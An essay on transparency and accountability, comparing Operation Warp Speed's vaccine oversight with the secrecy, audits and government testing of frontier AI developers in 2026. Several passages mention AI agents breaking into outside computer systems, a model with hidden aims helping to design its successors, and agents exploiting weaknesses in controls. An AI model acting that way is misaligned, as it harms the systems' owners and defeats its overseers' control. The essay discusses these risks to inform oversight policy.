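The companies in Operation Warp Speed showed the public much more of their science. In September 2020, while the president was pressing for a vaccine before the November election, Moderna, Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson published the full plans for their main trials. Outside scientists could see how many illnesses would trigger the first look at the data, and some objected that a company might declare success after a few mostly mild cases. In October the FDA asked for about two months of follow-up before it would consider authorising a vaccine.

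The results were public as well. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, against 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so anyone could work out the protection:

1 − 8/162 = 95%.

The FDA posted its own analysis, and independent advisers debated it in a live broadcast before each of the first two authorisations.

The records behind these summaries were harder to get. When a group of doctors and scientists requested the FDA's file on the Pfizer vaccine, the agency had 329,000 pages to check for private and confidential information. It proposed to release 500 a month, which would have taken 55 years. In January 2022 a judge ordered it to release 55,000 a month.

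Some secrecy protected the trials themselves. While each trial was running, only its board of independent experts could see who had received the vaccine, because doctors and volunteers might have behaved differently if they knew. The boards could still warn officials about problems. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial. Within a day the trial's board had told officials that the company might have used outdated data, and the officials made the warning public. AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%.

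The contracts were much less open. The Pentagon sent about $6 billion of the programme's money through Advanced Technology International, a company that manages research consortia for the government, and this made the agreements harder to obtain. European governments kept their prices confidential until a Belgian minister posted them online by mistake in December 2020, revealing that the EU was paying €1.78 a dose for AstraZeneca's vaccine. A few weeks later South Africa agreed to pay $5.25, more than twice as much. A South African health official said that richer countries paid less because they had helped fund the research. That may have been fair, but buyers can't easily negotiate a lower price when they don't know what others pay.

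### Why AI developers need some secrets

An AI model's weights are a secret with no close equivalent in vaccines. A thief who copied them could run the model on rented computers, without the developer's safeguards, whereas a company that stole a vaccine recipe would still need a factory and trained staff.

The RAND Corporation's 2024 report on securing model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, including exploiting unknown software flaws, bribing or blackmailing employees, and breaking into data centres. It recommends keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. Security like this requires secrecy about buildings, networks and staff, but not about what a company's models can do, how they behaved in tests, or who is paying for them.

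Training methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember a good idea and take it elsewhere. Published methods, such as Google's transformer design, help every rival, including careless ones.

Fist and colleagues think developers take this argument too far. OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, and Google published measurements in 2022 of how models improve with more computing and data. Fist and colleagues argue that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most general findings of this kind, so publishing them would help the public and other scientists without changing who is ahead. They would keep secret the recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Outsiders would still have to trust each developer to say which of its findings were breakthroughs.

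### Models used only inside the company

Customers, journalists and academics can test a model once it is on sale, but not while only the developer's staff use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that competition could lead companies to keep their best models to themselves, possibly for as long as the models are in use. They worried most about a model with hidden aims helping to design its successors, and also feared that a company could build up great economic and political power unseen.

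Stix and colleagues note that American rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides already apply during research, before a product goes on sale. They also read more than 20 AI laws and bills and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover internal use. Regulators could therefore act, without new laws, on models used only inside a company if they knew the models existed.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026 that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the model had finished training in July and that two more followed by October. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain that staff had reported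 with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the increase matters more here than the exact figure.

Leaving out internal models can also hide a trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still support the argument that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump at Mythos. Adding the unreleased models to the graph refutes that argument.

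### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Most of this information about internal models comes from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of gains in training efficiency, figures on computing and staff, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees, though some especially sensitive subjects were off limits and Anthropic withheld a small amount of data.

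In return, Anthropic could black out anything not already public. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR published the rest on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. It also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but readers couldn't see the analysis behind that finding, the most important one for judging what happens next.

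Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is serious because explaining why research has sped up also shows others how to speed up theirs.

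METR did not say that Anthropic's cuts were wrong, but its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than it should on a question this important. Readers could check Pfizer's trial results with a single division, but those who doubt METR's estimate cannot recalculate it from the report.

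Anthropic also had a motive for caution unrelated to safety, since it was about to sell shares to the public. But the report it allowed was unflattering. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company mainly trying to avoid embarrassment would probably not have let METR see both.

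METR's earlier work with Anthropic involved less secrecy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its researchers read the full text and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Almost none of its conclusions depended on hidden material, although a company could have dropped out without the public knowing. Both studies mostly examined whether models might misbehave, which a company can describe without revealing how it trained them. The speed of research is harder to discuss openly, and it may be the subject governments most need to understand.

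### Between publishing everything and hiding it

One way to share secrets safely is to send someone to read them on site. Truman proposed this at Hanford when he offered to send a single officer. Fist and colleagues want staff from the government testing centre CAISI to work inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and internal models. Security clearances would slow this down. Anthropic's took 18 months, which is longer than most models stay at the frontier.

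Each inspector is also another target for spies. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors must also be able to say when they find a problem. The AstraZeneca board could warn officials without publishing the trial data, and METR could say that a public report was misleading without revealing the private one. Giving inspectors this right exposes very little of a company's secret information and makes its public statements easier to trust.

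Companies can instead disclose information only to the government. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI examine models before release, according to Claims Journal (2026). An agreement tied to release could miss a model that a company never plans to sell. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would close part of this gap. Developers would send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

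Congress tried something similar for nuclear secrets after the war. The 1946 Act required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of 18 senators and representatives "fully and currently informed", so later chairmen did not have to rely on a telephone assurance like the one Stimson gave during the war. But the committee became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters, and outside critics lacked the information to challenge it. With AI, the government may also be the company's customer or its opponent in court. Anthropic, for example, might reasonably hesitate to disclose its weaknesses to an administration that had called it a supply-chain risk.

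Staff can warn outsiders when official channels fail, but trade secret law limits what they may reveal. Since 2016, employees have been allowed to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected breach of the law, but a dangerous training run may not break any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, would also protect employees who report dangers to public safety. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar change for a government project, which would protect staff as long as they reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

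Delay can also reduce the harm of publishing. Six days after Hiroshima, the US government released a long account of the physics and organisation behind the bomb, leaving out most of the engineering. The account showed scientists what they could discuss and gave voters a basis for debate. It was also a useful guide for Soviet scientists, and Moscow printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Quist notes that officials had given little thought to what to declassify until the war was nearly over. A partnership could set a publication date at the start, so that nobody has to argue for openness later with people who are used to secrecy.

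The right publication delay for AI is probably short. If METR is correct that a year now brings as much progress at Anthropic as two years did before, evidence published a year late is as outdated as two-year-old evidence used to be. Some facts also stop being sensitive quickly. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic chose to reveal roughly how much computing it had used to train most of that year's models. A government that pays for research could ask for test results immediately, evidence about the pace of progress after six months, and training methods only once competitors have caught up.

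Governments need not delay publishing contract terms, except any that would expose a military operation or a security weakness. Britain published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are short and do not commit either side to spending anything. A better test of openness would be whether it publishes the agreements behind its AI Biosecurity Lab, including the terms on what the companies may withdraw and how much notice they must give.

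## Who checks the government and the companies

Holding the parties to a published contract takes a standard, a judge independent of the people being judged, access to the evidence, and a consequence for failure. A restaurant inspection has all four. The hygiene code is the standard, the inspector works for the city and can enter the kitchen, and the owner of a filthy kitchen can lose the licence. Inspections would protect diners much less if the inspector had to rely on the owner's photographs or could only offer advice.

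### The vaccines and the FDA

Operation Warp Speed met all four conditions for the vaccines themselves. In June 2020 the FDA told companies that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective in a trial with a placebo group. FDA staff did their own analysis of the trial data and could inspect the factories. No company could distribute a vaccine without the FDA's permission, whatever its contract with the government said. The government had ordered AstraZeneca's vaccine, but the FDA never authorised it, and in 2022 the company dropped its plan to apply.

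The weak point was the FDA's independence, because the agency is part of HHS, the department that was paying for much of the vaccine work. In March 2020 the FDA allowed emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had praised as a COVID-19 treatment, and it reversed the decision in June because the drug probably did not work. On 11 December the White House chief of staff told the FDA commissioner to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign, according to press reports that the commissioner disputed. The FDA authorised it that evening. The evidence for this vaccine was strong, so the pressure almost certainly affected the timing at most, but it might have mattered much more with a weaker candidate.

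By then, scientists and companies had made it harder for politicians to push through a bad vaccine. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, said in August that he would resign if the agency authorised one that did not work. In September nine companies promised not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The promise had no legal force, but a company that broke it would still have needed the FDA's authorisation.

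### Emergent's contaminated doses

In June 2020 officials ordered about $628 million of work, mostly reserved factory space, from Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company. They added it to a 2012 contract instead of holding a new competition. Washington Technology's *Agencies lean on contracts without competition to meet COVID response needs* (2020) listed Emergent's total that summer as $642.8 million, the second-largest of any pandemic contractor. A manufacturing expert on the programme's staff warned in June that Emergent's Baltimore factory had too few trained workers and would need close watching.

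Emergent's factory made the main ingredient for two vaccines at once, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson's tests showed that Emergent had contaminated a batch of its vaccine with AstraZeneca's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors visited in April and found poorly trained staff, peeling paint and unsealed bags of waste. The factory stopped production for more than three months. The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of it and moved AstraZeneca's work elsewhere. In June the FDA released two batches and rejected several others.

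HHS and Emergent ended the contract that November. Two House committees concluded in 2022 that the company's failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, and that staff had removed warning labels from containers before an FDA visit to avoid drawing attention to the containers. Emergent said it had been open with the agency.

The contaminated doses never reached patients, so the check on the product worked, even though the government had paid for the factory space and badly wanted the vaccine. Oversight of the contractor was much weaker. Officials received a warning in June 2020 but acted on it only after Emergent had spoiled a batch, probably because they had few other factories to turn to.

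### What speed excuses

GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found gaps in how agencies reported their pandemic awards, which included $8.9 billion for developing and making vaccines. Agencies did not always mark an award as pandemic-related in the public database, or give information about who received the money.

GAO recommended better reporting, but two of the departments resisted. The Pentagon said it was unlikely to use other transactions in future emergencies, so changing the database was not worth the cost, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021). The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation outright. GAO disagreed with both departments but cannot require them to adopt its recommendations.

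Amanda Arnold interviewed officials from the programme for her doctoral research. In Issues in Science and Technology, she criticises it for setting aside the usual checks on money and scientific advice. Under other transaction agreements, losing bidders have few remedies, and outsiders cannot easily follow money that passes through a third party. The committee that Congress created to coordinate medical emergency planning had no formal role. A senior Pentagon official told her that leaving the health experts out of the leadership was part of the "magic combination" that made quick decisions possible.

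Arnold nonetheless thinks other transactions were probably the right choice in 2020, because the ordinary rules are too slow for a crisis. The Federal Acquisition Regulation is 1,988 pages long, while the guide to other transactions is 53. She would like the government to reconsider both.

The need for speed is a very strong defence for skipping checks before an award. If the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, a week's delay would have cost $182 billion, about six times the highest estimate of the programme's total cost. Waiting a week would have been worse than giving every dollar to the wrong firm at the wrong price, assuming that a week spent on competition would have delayed the vaccines by a week. The need for speed does not excuse poor records, because officials could have entered a recipient's name in a database a month after signing the agreement without delaying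 any doses.

### Voluntary checks on AI

No American agency has the power over AI models that the FDA has over drugs. The federal government relies mainly on three voluntary arrangements: an accord that six companies signed at the White House, testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre, and a framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | What it may see | Who reads the findings | What follows a failure |
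|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of vaccines | Congress, by law | Trial data and factories | The FDA, its advisers and the public | The company cannot sell the product |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The company is supposed to fix the problem |
| Commerce Department testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | The company agrees to let the government test | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | The company and federal agencies | No set consequence |
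| Executive order of June 2026 | The president, who gave the job to security agencies | The most capable models, for up to 30 days before wider release | Federal agencies, which may share results with developers | No set consequence |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They had met after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control:

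1. Technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

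The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how auditors should test, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The companies will agree on common standards at regular meetings. That could bring legal trouble, because private plaintiffs have already filed competition suits accusing them of coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

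The accord may not have changed much inside the companies. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the leading developers, argues in *Incumbent Advantage* that all six already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that some had publicly demanded stricter rules than the ones they signed. The change was larger on the government's side. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the evaluators' work "pseudoscience".

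The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters.

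The companies will hire auditors up to a month before there are standards to audit against. The board committees may well meet before there is an audit to discuss, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds a similar flaw in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which lists obligations such as outside audits but not the steps that have to come before them.

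National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that three government agencies issued in October for companies that train or test AI agents. Under these practices, companies should limit what each agent can reach, build ways to shut agents down quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. Auditors could use the practices in the meantime, and could check most of them without deciding whether a model is safe in general.

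### Auditors whom the company pays

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. The company can also limit what the auditor sees, much as Anthropic limited what METR could publish, or replace the auditor with a more agreeable one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests how much auditors' independence can matter. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that the auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

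AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigned the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than it is for pollution, because smoke is much easier to measure than a model's hidden tendencies, and few organisations have the skills. A company would also have to reveal its secrets to an auditor it had not chosen.

American accounting offers a compromise in which listed companies pick and pay their auditors, but a board supervises those auditors. Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved. The board inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Congress also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. California took a step in this direction with laws signed in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Illinois requires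 safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the FDA's approach. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the most capable models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million.

The accord might have some legal force in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It could also sue a developer that advertised an independent audit and never held one. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over incidents with AI agents, and AI Central reports that the agency also plans to demand evidence from METR. Unlike an auditor, the FTC can go to court to get documents a company doesn't want to hand over.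 But companies may show evaluators less if they expect the evidence to end up with investigators.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to the president and the White House chief of staff, and have 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the government should do about them. That deadline falls around 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' January deadline, so the task force will probably write its report before it can learn much from the audits.

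The task force's role in the accord is informal. As of early October, nothing the White House had released gave it a role in enforcement, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton said after the first meeting that it had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure the companies kept their promises, and the December dates came from a meeting with it. It can ask questions and embarrass a company that misses a date, but it has no test results of its own and no power to punish.

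Its members are also poorly placed to judge neutrally. Clayton's job is intelligence. Michael wants AI for the armed forces and still calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. If the government took shares in the companies, it would add a financial conflict of interest.

The task force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Sacks, who has already dismissed a main method of providing accountability, sits on that council.

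### The testing agreements

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under the 2024 agreements, it could test major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Microsoft did not sign the White House accord. Meta signed it but was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

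The centre can examine things that ordinary users cannot. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so its staff can learn what the models can do as well as what they usually refuse to do. The centre can also test in classified settings with experts from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

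It has done this on a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If its budget was the same throughout the 21 months between the first agreements and May 2026, it spent less than $450,000 per evaluation on average, even if all the money went to evaluations.

AP also reported in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, but it could also let officials who want American companies to win a race with China soften an unwelcome result. Nobody outside could tell, because the centre's results are no longer public.

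The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave security agencies the leading role in testing models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any requirement to get a licence or permission before releasing a model, so a company can still release one that does badly in testing.

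*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when testing would start. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The government has good reason to hide the test questions from developers and criminals, but much less reason to hide the rules on who takes part and what happens to the results.

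*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody else can catch its mistakes. It suggests adding reviewers from research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings, and because they rarely work for private clients, they would not depend on the developers' money. They would still depend on Pentagon funding, so they would be better at judging the companies than the government.

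The government can seriously harm a developer, as its export restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. But officials can impose such restrictions without publishing a standard or a test result. A company that cooperates with testing cannot be sure that good results will protect it, and a company with bad results may face no consequences.

### Checks on the government

Courts can stop the government, but only after someone with a direct stake sues. Taxpayers usually cannot sue over how the government spends their money, and a company that likes its agreement has no reason to sue. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain designations, and won in one court and lost in another.

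Congress controls federal spending, can summon officials and can write rules for how agencies use AI. Its defence law of December 2025 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track whether the AI they buy or build is effective, safe and lawful. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) calls this framework "threadbare" compared with partly overlapping guidance that the Biden White House issued in 2024, which included independent reviews and protection for whistleblowers. Toh still welcomes the framework as a sign that Congress does not intend to leave military and intelligence AI to the president alone.

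Congress may not learn of an agreement in time to question it. In 2025 the law required the Pentagon to notify Congress before making any "other transaction" agreement worth more than $500 million. The Pentagon's four prototype agreements with AI companies that year exceeded $500 million in total, but none did individually, so it did not have to notify Congress of any of them.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can examine agreements known as other transactions as well as standard contracts. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised how officials awarded and tracked other transactions made through consortia, which handled much of the vaccine money. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a joint committee of inspectors general, reported in *Observations* (2021) that companies new to federal contracting had received $4.4 billion of pandemic contracts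 in fiscal year 2020, and that agencies had taken back $128 million of such commitments.

The president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including those at the Pentagon and HHS. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate them.

GAO answers to Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its staff. The law generally lets it inspect a company's records under a Pentagon prototype agreement worth more than $5 million. Companies that have not recently accepted government audits under another agreement are exempt, and a senior official can waive this right to inspect. The exemption suits the "nontraditional" firms that these agreements, a type of "other transaction", are meant to attract.

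Competing bidders may have the strongest motive to challenge bad contract awards, since they know the market and lose money when officials choose badly. A company that loses a bid for a standard contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally decides within 100 days while work on the contract is paused. More than half of the $17.8 billion that agencies had spent on critical pandemic contracts by mid-June 2020 involved no competition, according to Law360's *GAO Says Most Of $17.8B In COVID-19 Deals Not Competitive* (2020), so there were often no losing bidders to protest.

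When an agency uses an other transaction, GAO normally reviews only whether the agency was allowed to use one, not whether it chose the right company. Even this limited review can lead to a ruling against the agency. In 2018 the Army gave REAN Cloud, which helps customers move to cloud computing, a production agreement worth up to $950 million without a competition, based on an earlier prototype. Oracle, a rival, protested. The Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million, and GAO then ruled that the Army had not met the conditions for skipping a competition, partly because the prototype agreement did not mention production.

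SpaceX was less successful when it challenged the Air Force's choice of three rivals for about $2.3 billion of rocket development. In 2019 the court that usually hears contract disputes decided it had no power over these other transactions. SpaceX had to start again in an ordinary federal court in California, where it lost in 2020. Judges have since disagreed about which court should hear such cases.

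An AI company that wanted to know why the Pentagon had picked the start-up Reflection for its classified networks would face the same uncertainty. If the deal was a standard contract, a losing bidder could protest, and its lawyers could normally see how officials had compared the offers. If it was an other transaction, like the 2025 prototype agreements, the rival might have no better way to find out than Senator Warren, who had to ask in a letter.
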